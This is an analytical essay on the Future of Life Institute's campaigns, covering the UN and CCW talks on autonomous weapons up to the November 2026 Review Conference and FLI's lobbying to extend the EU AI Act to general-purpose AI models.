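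The expert group's work led up to the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. These conferences take place about every five years and can give the experts a new task. Many states wanted the group to negotiate a treaty, but the United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, and Russia opposed new law. The parties agreed only that the group would meet for another ten days in 2022. In November 2023 they told it to "consider and formulate" elements of a possible instrument in time for the next Review Conference in 2026, without deciding whether that instrument would be binding.

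Supporters of a treaty had meanwhile gone to the UN General Assembly in New York, where states vote and no state has a veto. Its resolutions are not binding, but the votes on them show how many governments support a request.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Consultations in New York in 2025 |
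| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Completion of the elements in Geneva, with a view to later negotiations |
| October 2026 (committee stage) | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations under the CCW |

The requests became stronger over three years while support stayed about the same, which is progress for the campaign. The opposition also became stronger. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no. By October 2026 the United States and Israel had joined them, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

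In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. They appealed again in August 2026, when The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported a warning that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line". By then there was no chance of finishing a treaty in time, and the deadline had in practice become one for starting negotiations, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes it.

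### FLI in 2026

In early September 2026, the expert group held its last session before the Review Conference. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that diplomats were unsure the group would agree on anything. The group did adopt a report with elements for a possible instrument, after American and Russian representatives had pushed to delete or weaken several widely supported passages. More than 70 states signed joint statements at the session saying they were ready to begin negotiating a binding instrument in November.

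On 23 September FLI helped host a forum in New York, during the week when heads of government gather for the UN General Assembly. Its partners were six governments (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines), the UN's human rights office, the Red Cross, and The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded. In the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026), Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said the CCW's parties must decide in November to start negotiations. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, wanted rules that would also assure states that restraint would not harm their security. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, called the September report a floor to build on.

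States had agreed on possible elements of an instrument but had left open whether it would be legally binding. Anna Hehir, who leads FLI's work on military AI, overstated this agreement when she said at the forum that they had "already agreed by consensus to a draft text".

The forum was very different from *Slaughterbots*. FLI was now working with foreign ministries and the Red Cross as an ordinary diplomatic campaign would, and none of these partners seems to have minded being associated with the film. The sponsorship shows that FLI had access, but the governments on the list already supported a treaty, and FLI was helping them press others.

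FLI also commissioned a poll from the company Dynata to show European governments what their voters thought. In the poll, which Løvold cites, 94 per cent of British respondents backed a treaty to control AI weapons, and support was about as strong in France and Germany. That is far above the 61 per cent who opposed autonomous weapons in the 2021 Ipsos poll, but the questions differed. People who want only mild limits can support a treaty to "control" weapons, so the 94 per cent can't all be counted as supporters of a ban.

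### Two proposals for a mandate

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed that states negotiate a new protocol. Under their plan, which Løvold (2026) describes in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, an expert group open to all parties would meet for 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft protocol that year. The seven left the prohibitions to the negotiators, who would build on the elements from September.

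Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee at the Review Conference, circulated a slower version on 23 October. It allowed 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028 but would still produce a draft protocol. Løvold writes that the United States and Russia had made clear they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

The dispute was still largely about whether existing law is enough. According to the legal news service Jurist, Russia again argued at the conference that it is, and cited a paper it submitted in 2024, in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Most governments replied that the people who wrote the existing laws of war did not have automated targeting decisions in mind.

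Existing law forbids attacks on civilians, whether a person or a machine selects the target. But it does not specify how much control a person must keep over a weapon that may find its own targets hours after launch, and most of the treaty's supporters wanted to settle that question.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia quickly blocked the agenda. States discussed the substance later that week, and a clear majority backed Schialer's plan. A dozen supported a one-year deadline. At the conference's midpoint, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

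Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed over the last two days. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. Somebody had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the wording of the 2023 mandate, which would have meant roughly carrying on as before. "Instrument or instruments" had appeared as a possible replacement for "protocol". Another sentence now suggested that the result would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

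On Friday afternoon, delegates saw a new proposal for a "framework protocol". Few seemed to know what this meant, since the convention is already a framework for protocols. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The talks ran past their deadline, and that evening The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal.

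The treaty's supporters made most of their concessions overnight. The proposed framework protocol became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then an instrument without that presumption. At about two in the morning, the text still called for states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three both were gone, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

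To diplomats, a mandate to negotiate a protocol implies that governments have decided to make law and are now arguing about its content. Under the text they adopted, the expert group will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. Either Russia or the United States can block that decision as well.

Løvold blames both countries in his headline, but the objections he describes from the final hours are Russian. It is hard to know what the United States would have done if Russia had given way. Its vote in October suggests that it would have resisted, and Russia's stubbornness may have made that unnecessary.

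### A step forward or an empty agreement

The Swiss foreign ministry and Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward, given that the consensus rule made a treaty mandate impossible for now. Nakamitsu spoke of a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that the outcome could be seen either positively or negatively. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

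Tegmark was harsher in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). He called the result "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years, and urged frustrated states to move the issue to another assembly.

The campaigners are right about the main point, because no government has accepted any new limit on its weapons, and nothing in the text obliges one to do so in 2028. But "empty" goes slightly too far. The experts had been working on elements of an instrument since 2023, and now they have to produce an instrument by a set date, which is more than the parties managed in 2021.

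### What FLI added

In May 2013, a month after the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began and before FLI existed, Pakistan became the first state to call for a ban. By the time FLI publicised its open letter in July 2015, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See, Cuba, Ghana and Bolivia had joined Pakistan. Twelve more governments, including Mexico, Argentina and Peru, followed before the first formal talks in November 2017.

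Judging by the dates, that increase probably had more to do with the schedule of CCW meetings than with the letter. Governments mostly announced their positions at those meetings, several at a time, as they had before the letter. Brazil and Iraq declared their support on 13 November 2017, the opening day of the talks where Russell presented the film, and Uganda did so four days later. The film had just come out, so it can hardly have decided Brazil's and Iraq's policy. Most of the early supporters also had small AI industries, whereas the United States and Britain, home to many of the researchers and companies that FLI had courted, continued to oppose a treaty.

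Austria came out for a ban on autonomous weapons in April 2018 and has since led much of the diplomacy. It held an international conference on the weapons in Vienna in 2024, where FLI's co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave a keynote speech. FLI helped Austria make its case there, but it had not persuaded Austria to support a ban, since the country had already held that position for six years.

Belgium is a more promising case for the influence of scientists. In late 2017, Belgian researchers wrote to their government, as colleagues in Canada and Australia did to theirs, and in 2018 Belgium's parliament called for a ban. In 2026 Belgium was among the seven states that proposed negotiations. Researchers elsewhere may have learned from FLI's 2015 letter that such appeals got attention. But the Belgian scientists made their own appeal, and they had closer ties to their members of parliament than an American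 nonprofit did.

France and Britain have also shifted their positions. Both rejected negotiations in 2018, but neither was among the five countries that voted no in October 2026. FLI polled voters in both countries that month, too late to explain a shift that had been under way for years. No government seems to have publicly credited FLI with changing its position. This is weak evidence against FLI's influence, since ministers seldom credit lobbyists for their policies, but it leaves little support for a strong claim that FLI had any.

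FLI's influence might also show in the content of the talks. The dispute in Geneva was about humanitarian law and human control over the use of force, which the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch had stressed from the start. FLI and Russell had put more weight on the danger that cheap weapons of mass destruction would spread to terrorists and dictators. A similar argument came up at the New York forum, where Musa said that the technology was becoming more accessible and would affect far more than a few advanced countries. But Musa, a defence minister, could have reached that view from four years of drone warfare in Ukraine, without FLI's help.

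FLI's most distinctive contribution was probably scientific authority, which the Campaign's human rights lawyers could not supply. Russell had been working with the Campaign before FLI existed and would no doubt have spoken in Geneva without FLI's help, but with fewer named supporters and perhaps no film.

FLI was also good at getting publicity, and still is. When the Review Conference ended, the Associated Press quoted Tegmark alongside Stop Killer Robots and Lex International. The effect of FLI's money is harder to assess. In 2018 FLI asked its readers to donate to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Davey described as unaffiliated with FLI and credited with leading the worldwide effort. After the large gift of 2021, FLI could pay for its own specialists, films and polls, which probably helped a campaign that already had a strategy and many member groups. But it is hard to argue that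 the seven governments would have stayed silent in 2026 without that spending.

### How much the veto explains

The campaign has failed by the standard of the 2015 letter, whose signatories wanted a ban before autonomous weapons spread. In 2026 there were reports of civilian deaths in Ukraine linked to such weapons. Activists told the Associated Press that armies have used drones that strike independently in some places, though not yet widely, so a treaty could still do some good. But it could no longer be preventive in the way the signatories had hoped.

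Campaigners reply that they persuaded most of the world and lost because of a voting rule. They are largely right. If the CCW's parties had decided by majority, they would almost certainly have begun negotiating a protocol in November 2026. More publicity in friendly countries would not have removed Russia's veto, and an organisation that works through open letters and public opinion is poorly placed to influence Russia.

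However, the size of the majority depends on the question. In October, 163 states voted for a resolution that called for negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be a treaty. Researchers who track national positions list 130 states that support a new treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 at the Review Conference, including states that were merely open to negotiating. By September, just over 70 had signed statements that they were ready to start, and seven put their names to the formal proposal. The numbers differ partly because the General Assembly includes many countries that have not joined the CCW. Still, many governments support a treaty but are not prepared to do much for one.

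The veto also applies only inside the CCW. In 1996 the convention's parties could agree only on weak restrictions on landmines, so Canada and other countries negotiated a complete ban outside it, which states signed in 1997. Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions that produced a treaty in 2008. Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, wanted governments to prepare a parallel process of this kind for autonomous weapons even before the Review Conference opened. The General Assembly could also adopt a treaty by vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus.

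Supporters of a treaty have had these options for years but have kept returning to Geneva, because a treaty without the United States and Russia would leave out two of the countries most likely to build the weapons. Neither joined the landmine treaty, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently left it because they fear a Russian attack. Persuading armies to give up a weapon they expect to need in the next war will be harder than persuading them to give up landmines, a fairly old weapon.

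Consensus also allowed any supporter of a treaty to block a decision, as Russia could. Stop Killer Robots had urged states beforehand to reject any mandate that left the outcome open, which it called "a meaningless waste of resources". When such a mandate came up for adoption in the early hours of 21 November, none of the seven sponsors blocked it. Doing so would have risked ending the Geneva talks altogether.

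## Lobbying to bring general-purpose AI into the EU AI Act

The European Union was a more promising place than Geneva for FLI to seek binding rules. No single government can veto an ordinary EU law, and companies outside Europe have to obey it if they want to sell there. The European Commission writes the first draft. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, each decide on their own changes and then negotiate a final version. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. FLI's main objection was that the draft placed hardly any duties on developers of general-purpose AI, such as OpenAI with its language model GPT-3.

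### A law built around uses

The Commission's draft followed EU product safety law, in which a manufacturer's duties depend on what a product is for. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace the draft's trouble with newer models to this concept of "intended purpose". A system would be high-risk if its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, intended it for a listed use such as screening job applicants. The provider would then have to manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the system was accurate and secure. The provider of a film recommendation system would have almost none of these duties.

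GPT-3 did not fit this scheme. It could draft adverts, answer medical questions or summarise CVs, but OpenAI had not built it specifically for any of these tasks. OpenAI could therefore sell access to the model without taking on a high-risk provider's duties, which would instead fall on a customer who turned it into a CV-screening product.

OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, ten months before the Commission's proposal, so the Commission had time to notice it. Boine and Rolnick explain the omission of general-purpose AI by path dependence, in which earlier decisions shape later ones. The Commission had set out its approach in a White Paper in February 2020, when debate centred on statistical tools such as COMPAS, which American officials used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Such a tool has one purpose, and the harm it can do depends largely on where people use it.

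### Two people in Brussels

FLI commented on the White Paper and published an open letter from European AI researchers before the Commission released its draft, according to FLI's *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*. FLI started work in Brussels in May 2021 with two new employees. Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat who had served in Iraq, led the lobbying. Risto Uuk, a policy researcher, had researched trustworthy AI for the Commission. In January 2022 they were still the whole team and were advertising for a third person.

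Brakel and Uuk said they had chosen the AI Act because it was the first AI law from a major regulator and could influence regulators elsewhere. They dealt mainly with the EU institutions but had also approached the governments of Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands, France and a few other countries. Uuk singled out France, which held the presidency of the Council in early 2022, and Czechia and Sweden, which were next in line. The presidency rotates among member states every six months, and the country holding it drafts the compromise texts that the other governments discuss.

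One questioner cited a study by Rauh (2019) of 2,200 Commission proposals, which suggested that a draft from the department responsible for the AI Act had a 40 to 55 per cent chance of becoming law as proposed. FLI therefore had a realistic chance of seeing the draft change, though not necessarily in the way it wanted. Uuk thought the biggest obstacle was that very few people worked on the issues that concerned FLI, as one would expect when most of the AI risk community avoided lobbying.

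FLI also set up a website about the law, artificialintelligenceact.eu, with the text of the Act, analyses, news of the negotiations and, later, a tool that helps companies check which rules apply to them. Its introductory page, *The AI Act* (Uuk, 2021), is dated 27 August 2021 and offers a fortnightly newsletter. The address could easily suggest an official EU site, but the site belongs to FLI, which was lobbying on the same law and posted one of its own lobbying papers there. The site was probably a shrewd use of a small team's time, because people who would never have read an FLI position paper needed a convenient copy of the Act.

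### The Slovenian exemption

The Future of Life Institute published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* on 4 August 2021. FLI consulted researchers and think tanks on the paper, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. According to a reader's summary, *Literature note on Future of Life*, FLI asked lawmakers to account for the full and future risks of AI, strengthen the protection of fundamental rights, and boost innovation in Europe. As an example of existing risks, FLI cited GPT-3, which often wrote sentences linking Muslims to shootings, bombs and murder.

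Slovenia, which held the Council presidency, circulated the first compromise text on 29 November, after 18 governments had sent in written comments. The text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added an Article 52a, "General purpose AI systems". The article mainly exempted these systems, which FLI had wanted the law to cover.

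Under Article 52a, merely selling or using a general-purpose AI system would not bring it under the Act. The Slovenian presidency added in a recital, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read a law, that these systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Its proposal would have written into law a gap left by the Commission's draft. Any company that sold or used such a system for a high-risk purpose, or built it into a high-risk product, would count as the provider and have all of a provider's duties. The statement that the original developer "should cooperate, as appropriate" appeared only in the recital, and recitals create no duties of their own.

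The Council of the EU's presidency had given its reason for this in a progress report a week earlier, which described cases in which a developer has little or no influence over whether somebody else's product complies with the law. OpenAI, for example, has little influence over whether a CV-screening tool built on GPT-3 complies. But the company that makes the tool also has little influence over how OpenAI trained GPT-3, and the Slovenian text did not address this second problem. In the same report, several governments worried that small companies could not afford to comply.

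Shrishak and Uuk (2022), in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof*, complained that the new article still failed to address the harms these systems cause. They cited a language model that Meta had just released to researchers. Meta admitted that the model was prone to toxic language and stereotypes, yet under the article its users would have to make it safe. Shrishak worked for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, one of several rights organisations that FLI worked with.

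### What FLI asked for

FLI set out its alternative in *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (March 2022). It wrote each request as finished legal text, followed by a justification, so that a member of the European Parliament could copy the text into an amendment. It also noted where a member or committee had already suggested something similar. For instance, Axel Voss, a German conservative, had proposed a version of FLI's main request.

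Two months later, FLI repeated the part on general-purpose AI in a separate paper with more background, *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). It defined a general-purpose system as one that is "able to perform generally applicable functions", such as recognising speech or answering questions, and that can have multiple intended and unintended purposes. FLI took most of this wording from the Slovenian presidency's recital but attached the opposite consequence to the definition.

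Under FLI's Article 4a, providers of these systems would have to do the following:

- meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full
- meet the other requirements for high-risk systems "to the fullest extent possible"
- assess how people might foreseeably misuse the system
- give safety information and instructions to users and other companies in the supply chain
- check regularly for new risks, including risks in new uses
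- register the system in a public EU database.

FLI's Article 4b was the most demanding. Before selling a general-purpose system, such as a language model, the provider would need a conformity assessment involving a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to check products. The assessment would cover the provider's quality management and technical documentation. Under the Commission's draft, providers of most high-risk systems on its list of uses, including software that decides who gets a job interview, could do this check themselves. Of the listed systems, only those that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features needed an outside body.

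FLI defended this by pointing out that one language model can be the basis for several hundred products, so a single flaw can spread to all of them. It also argued that companies can apply software to new fields much faster than the EU can pass new laws, so the Act should cover general-purpose systems by default. These are good reasons to check the model as well as the products, but weaker reasons to use a notified body, since few notified bodies in 2022 could have had much experience assessing large language models.

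The drafting was also unclear in places. A notified body would struggle to certify that a company had met a requirement "to the fullest extent possible", because nobody had defined what was possible. FLI's Article 4c covered cases where a second company adapts a developer's model. FLI explained that both companies should then count as providers, but the article's last sentence made the developer the provider "unless" certain conditions applied, and those same conditions made the second company a provider. OpenAI could therefore have argued that its duties ended when a customer's began.

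FLI's examples of harm in the May paper were extremist content, bias against Muslims, leaks of personal data, and a GPT-3 chatbot that told someone to commit suicide. The chatbot did this in a health technology company's test, which involved no real patient. The paper does not mention human extinction.

### The French and Czech texts

On 13 May 2022, France replaced Article 52a with three new articles in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). Providers of general-purpose systems that could be used for a high-risk purpose or in a high-risk product would now have to meet most of the high-risk requirements. These included risk management, data quality, documentation, and accuracy and security, but not human oversight or record-keeping. Providers would also have to give other companies the information they needed to comply, subject to protection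 for trade secrets.

This reversed the Slovenian position and brought the Council much closer to FLI. The new articles were numbered 4a to 4c, as FLI's proposals had been in March. The matching numbers are weaker evidence of influence than they look, because parliamentary committees were also proposing amendments to an Article 4a, and FLI knew that France was considering the number.

France did not accept FLI's request for outside assessment. Providers would check their own documentation and design process and could skip the usual check of their quality management. Small and medium-sized companies would be exempt, and any other provider could avoid the new duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. France also based its definition on what the provider "intended" a system to do, rather than on what the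 system was "able" to do, as FLI had. FLI had noted that GPT-3 unexpectedly learned to write simple computer programs, and a definition based on intention is less suited to such unexpected abilities.

The French presidency also had to deal with the high-risk requirements' repeated references to a system's intended purpose. For example, a provider must test whether the system is accurate enough for that purpose, which makes little sense for a model without one. France's solution was to replace "intended purpose" with any possible high-risk use. GPT-3's provider could then have had to prepare for uses in all eight areas on the Commission's list, which included education, employment, policing and migration. Boine and Rolnick consider general-purpose AI a poor fit for a law built around end uses.

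Czechia took over the presidency in July. Its final version, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), would apply all the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could have high-risk uses, but only after the Commission had written further rules adapting the requirements to such systems. The Commission would have 18 months from the Act's entry into force to write these rules, and would first have to consult and assess their likely effects. The presidency assured governments that they would "keep the final say" over the rules. The text kept self-assessment and the opt-out for providers that excluded all high-risk uses. It would also require providers to act on any misuse they learned of, whereas the French text let them wait for "statistically significant trends".

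The governments' ambassadors approved this text unanimously on 18 November 2022, and ministers adopted it on 6 December. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, twelve days after the ambassadors' approval and a year after Slovenia had first put general-purpose AI into the draft. Boine and Rolnick write that European policymakers noticed a gap after ChatGPT's release and then decided to add provisions on general-purpose AI. That may describe the Parliament's later work, but it does not fit the Council's.

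### A start-up that screens CVs

Suppose a European start-up uses GPT-3 to build a tool that reads CVs and ranks the applicants, and sells it to employers. The tool would be a high-risk system because recruitment was on the Commission's list of high-risk uses. The duties of the start-up and OpenAI under each version would have been roughly as follows.

| Version | OpenAI's duties for GPT-3 | The start-up's duties for its tool |
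|---|---|---|
| Commission draft, April 2021 | No high-risk duties, since GPT-3 has no high-risk intended purpose | All the duties of a high-risk provider, with self-assessment |
| Slovenian Article 52a, November 2021 | Expressly none, though it "should cooperate" | The same |
| FLI's proposal, March and May 2022 | The six duties in FLI's Article 4a, plus an outside assessment before sale | The same, but with safety information from OpenAI and a model that outsiders have assessed |
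| Council position, December 2022 | Adapted high-risk requirements once the Commission has written them, with self-assessment, plus a duty to share information. None of this applies if OpenAI validly excludes all high-risk uses | The same, with information from OpenAI unless OpenAI has opted out |

The start-up has the full set of duties in every row. FLI's proposal, which it often described as reducing the burden on small companies, would have made these duties easier to carry out by giving OpenAI duties as well. It would not have removed any of the start-up's duties.

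Under the Commission's draft, a start-up that used GPT-3 in a tool for ranking job applicants would be responsible for the training data, which had to be representative, complete and free of errors, even though the start-up had never seen it. To check whether the tool gave lower rankings to applicants with Muslim names, the start-up could submit pairs of CVs that differed only in the name and compare the rankings. If it found a bias, it could adjust the tool or stop using GPT-3, but it could not retrain the model. Article 52a would have left it in the same position.

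Under FLI's proposal, OpenAI would have had to look for problems like this before selling access to GPT-3, pass on what it found, and convince an outside assessor. Researchers had already reported the model's bias against Muslims, so OpenAI could hardly have claimed that the problem was unforeseeable. The assessor might still have missed it, since a general examination of GPT-3 would not necessarily include testing it on CVs.

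Under the Council's position, OpenAI could have opted out by writing in its instructions that nobody may use GPT-3 for any high-risk purpose. The start-up would then have had to find another model or ignore the instructions, and OpenAI would not have owed it any help in either case. The opt-out would fail if OpenAI had sufficient reason to expect misuse, and it probably would have had one if it knew recruiters were using its model. But a regulator would have had to establish that, perhaps years after the start-up had begun ranking applicants. If OpenAI had not opted out, the start-up could have asked it for information as soon as the Act applied, while waiting for the Commission's further rules.

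### The argument over risk

The software industry opposed all of this. On 27 September 2022, two days before governments discussed the Czech text, ten associations urged the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act. BSA (2022), the business software trade association that led the statement, said that including it would "overturn the Act's risk-based approach", put "virtually impossible" duties on low-risk AI, harm open-source development and slow the use of AI in Europe. BusinessEurope, which represents employers, also argued that broad regulation of these systems went against the Act's logic.

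They used "risk-based" to mean that the law should restrict dangerous uses and leave other uses alone. One customer may use a language model to write birthday cards while another uses the same model to assess asylum claims. Regulating the model makes every customer pay for safeguards, while regulating only its use in asylum claims spares the customer writing birthday cards from paying for safeguards it does not need.

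The objection works well against FLI's proposal, which would have required an outside assessment even for a general-purpose system that nobody used for anything risky. FLI's definition made this worse by including speech recognition among its "generally applicable functions", so a fairly modest transcription program might have counted if it had enough different uses. The Council's version was more faithful to the original approach because it covered only systems that could have high-risk uses, but that condition excludes very few large language models.

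FLI replied that if the model were left out, the duties would fall entirely on the companies that used it, many of them small. It borrowed this argument from a paper by ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI. Those companies might find the work too expensive or technically impossible, and could lose access to the best models as a result. This was a clever argument to make in Brussels, where governments were already worried about small firms, and it turned the industry's own point about innovation against it. It was also largely correct, since the start-up in the CV example cannot correct or document training data it has never seen.

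ALLAI thought that relying on developers to help their customers voluntarily or by contract, as the industry could have proposed, would leave customers dependent on the developer and without adequate redress if the model caused damage. That is a fair criticism, but FLI's articles did not include a right to compensation either. FLI addressed liability separately, in comments to the Commission.

The point about open-source development was harder for FLI to answer. It described the creators of general-purpose systems as "almost exclusively large multinational companies" from the United States or China. Yet its own list of influential systems included GPT-NeoX-20B, built and given away by EleutherAI, a loose collective of mostly volunteer researchers. A company like Google could afford an outside assessment much more easily than a group like EleutherAI. France's exemption for small companies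 dealt with this problem, but it also left out any small developer that built a powerful model.

In October 2022, FLI published a letter from ten civil society organisations, including the digital rights groups European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now and Bits of Freedom. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) quotes from it. The signatories wanted developers of general-purpose AI to have duties before they put a system on the market, and responsibility to be shared according to each company's "level of control, resources and capabilities". They wrote that only a handful of companies, all very well resourced, provided general-purpose systems.

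The alliance helped FLI because these groups had experience in EU politics and cared about bias and surveillance, which concerned many members of the Parliament. FLI had earlier backed a statement on the Act by European Digital Rights. Brakel said many people he met in Brussels were unaware of long-term risks from AI but generally receptive.

Neither the letter nor the industry's statement seems to have changed the Council's position. Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* reports that the provisions on general-purpose AI did not change between the Czech text of late September and the final position. By the time the letter appeared, its signatories could realistically hope to influence only the Parliament, whose main committees planned to vote in early 2023.

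### A wider ban on manipulation

FLI's second major request was about AI that manipulates people. The Commission proposed to ban systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to distort somebody's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. Subliminal techniques are a small part of what worries people about manipulation. A recommendation system can push someone towards extremism using posts they read consciously, and its designers may only have wanted to keep them on the site longer.

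In its March 2022 paper, the Future of Life Institute proposed three changes to the ban. The first was to remove the condition about subliminal techniques. The second was to cover unintended harm, so the institute opposed Voss's suggestion to require an "objective" of distorting behaviour. It cited internal Facebook research that attributed 64 per cent of cases of people joining extremist groups to automated recommendations. The third was to add harm to "society at large", because some systems may damage an election or the rule of law without seriously hurting any one person.

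FLI's example of harm to society was poor. FLI said that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had targeted voters in the Brexit referendum, but the UK's data protection regulator had concluded in 2020 that the company was not involved in that campaign beyond some early enquiries. Boine and Rolnick, who discuss the company's work in American politics, point out that it relied on ordinary statistics and did not call its software AI.

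A more serious problem was that FLI proposed to ban any system that significantly distorts a person's behaviour "or causes or is likely to cause" significant harm. Because of the first "or", meeting either condition would be enough for a ban. An app that persuaded people to take up running might be illegal because it changed their behaviour, and a badly designed medical device might be illegal because it caused harm, even if it manipulated nobody. FLI's justification shows that it meant to ban manipulation that causes harm, so the wording was probably a mistake. But governments were unlikely to adopt such a broad ban, and an opponent could have used the mistake to dismiss the whole idea.

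In December 2022 the Council of the EU adopted a ban that covered systems with "the objective to or the effect of" distorting behaviour, so a company could no longer defend itself simply by saying it meant no harm. FLI had wanted the law to cover unintended effects, though others may have asked for this too. The Council kept the condition about subliminal techniques and did not extend the ban to cover harm to society.

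## What the final EU law kept and how much was the institute's doing

EU ministers adopted their position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT was released. By January ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and its popularity surprised EU legislators, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024). The ministers' position would already put duties on developers of general-purpose AI, but it left the details to the Commission. The Parliament was still working on its own version, so it had time to react.

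### The Parliament's version

On 14 June 2023 the Parliament adopted a text with a new Article 28b on "foundation models", large models that other companies adapt for their own products. Providers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, test their models for safety and cybersecurity, register the models in an EU database, and give documentation to the companies that built on them. These duties applied however customers used the model, whereas the Council's text let a provider avoid its duties by ruling out high-risk uses.

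Kai Zenner ran the office of Axel Voss, the German member of the Parliament who had proposed a version of FLI's main request. According to Gstrein and colleagues' summary of Zenner's account, the Parliament wanted to look at the whole chain of companies involved in a product so that developers could deal with a problem such as biased language early on, whatever the model was later used for. FLI had been making much the same argument since 2021.

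In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) supported Article 28b but wanted it to cover all general-purpose systems. By their classification, Anthropic's Claude was not a foundation model, because Anthropic then offered it only as a finished product. They feared that, to escape the duties, other developers might stop European start-ups from building on their models. They also wanted the law to cover systems that can act as well as write, such as a language model that chemists had adapted to synthesise molecules.

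Their main new request was for "know your customer" checks, which banks already carry out. A developer would ask its business customers how they planned to use a model, check later whether they were using it that way, and restrict or withdraw access if it found a risk.

### France, Germany and Italy object

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated the final text in the autumn of 2023, and general-purpose AI was one of the most disputed subjects. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed in a joint paper that the law should regulate uses of AI and leave the models to codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising young developer to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Gstrein and colleagues also list Spain among the governments that challenged the Parliament's approach.

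France was retreating from its earlier position. As president of the Council in May 2022, it had added binding duties for these developers to the draft, and all the member states' ambassadors had approved a later version. The three governments were therefore trying to remove duties the Council had already accepted.

They got part of what they wanted. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after a session that lasted 36 hours according to Gstrein and colleagues. The deal kept binding rules for all general-purpose models but applied the heavier ones only to the most capable. The Parliament approved the law in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025.

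### Two sets of duties

Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, share information with companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used in training. Developers that release their models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. The exemption avoids the difficulty that FLI's 2022 proposal would have created for volunteer groups such as EleutherAI.

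Under the Act, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since capability is hard to measure, the law uses computing power as a rough substitute. Under *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. It is supposed to adjust the threshold as the technology changes, but the figure was still the same in the text of July 2026.

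A standard estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is six times its parameters (adjustable numbers) times the tokens (word fragments) it learns from. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. FLI used GPT-3 as its main example of a model that needed regulation, but the heavier duties would not apply to it unless the Commission designated it.

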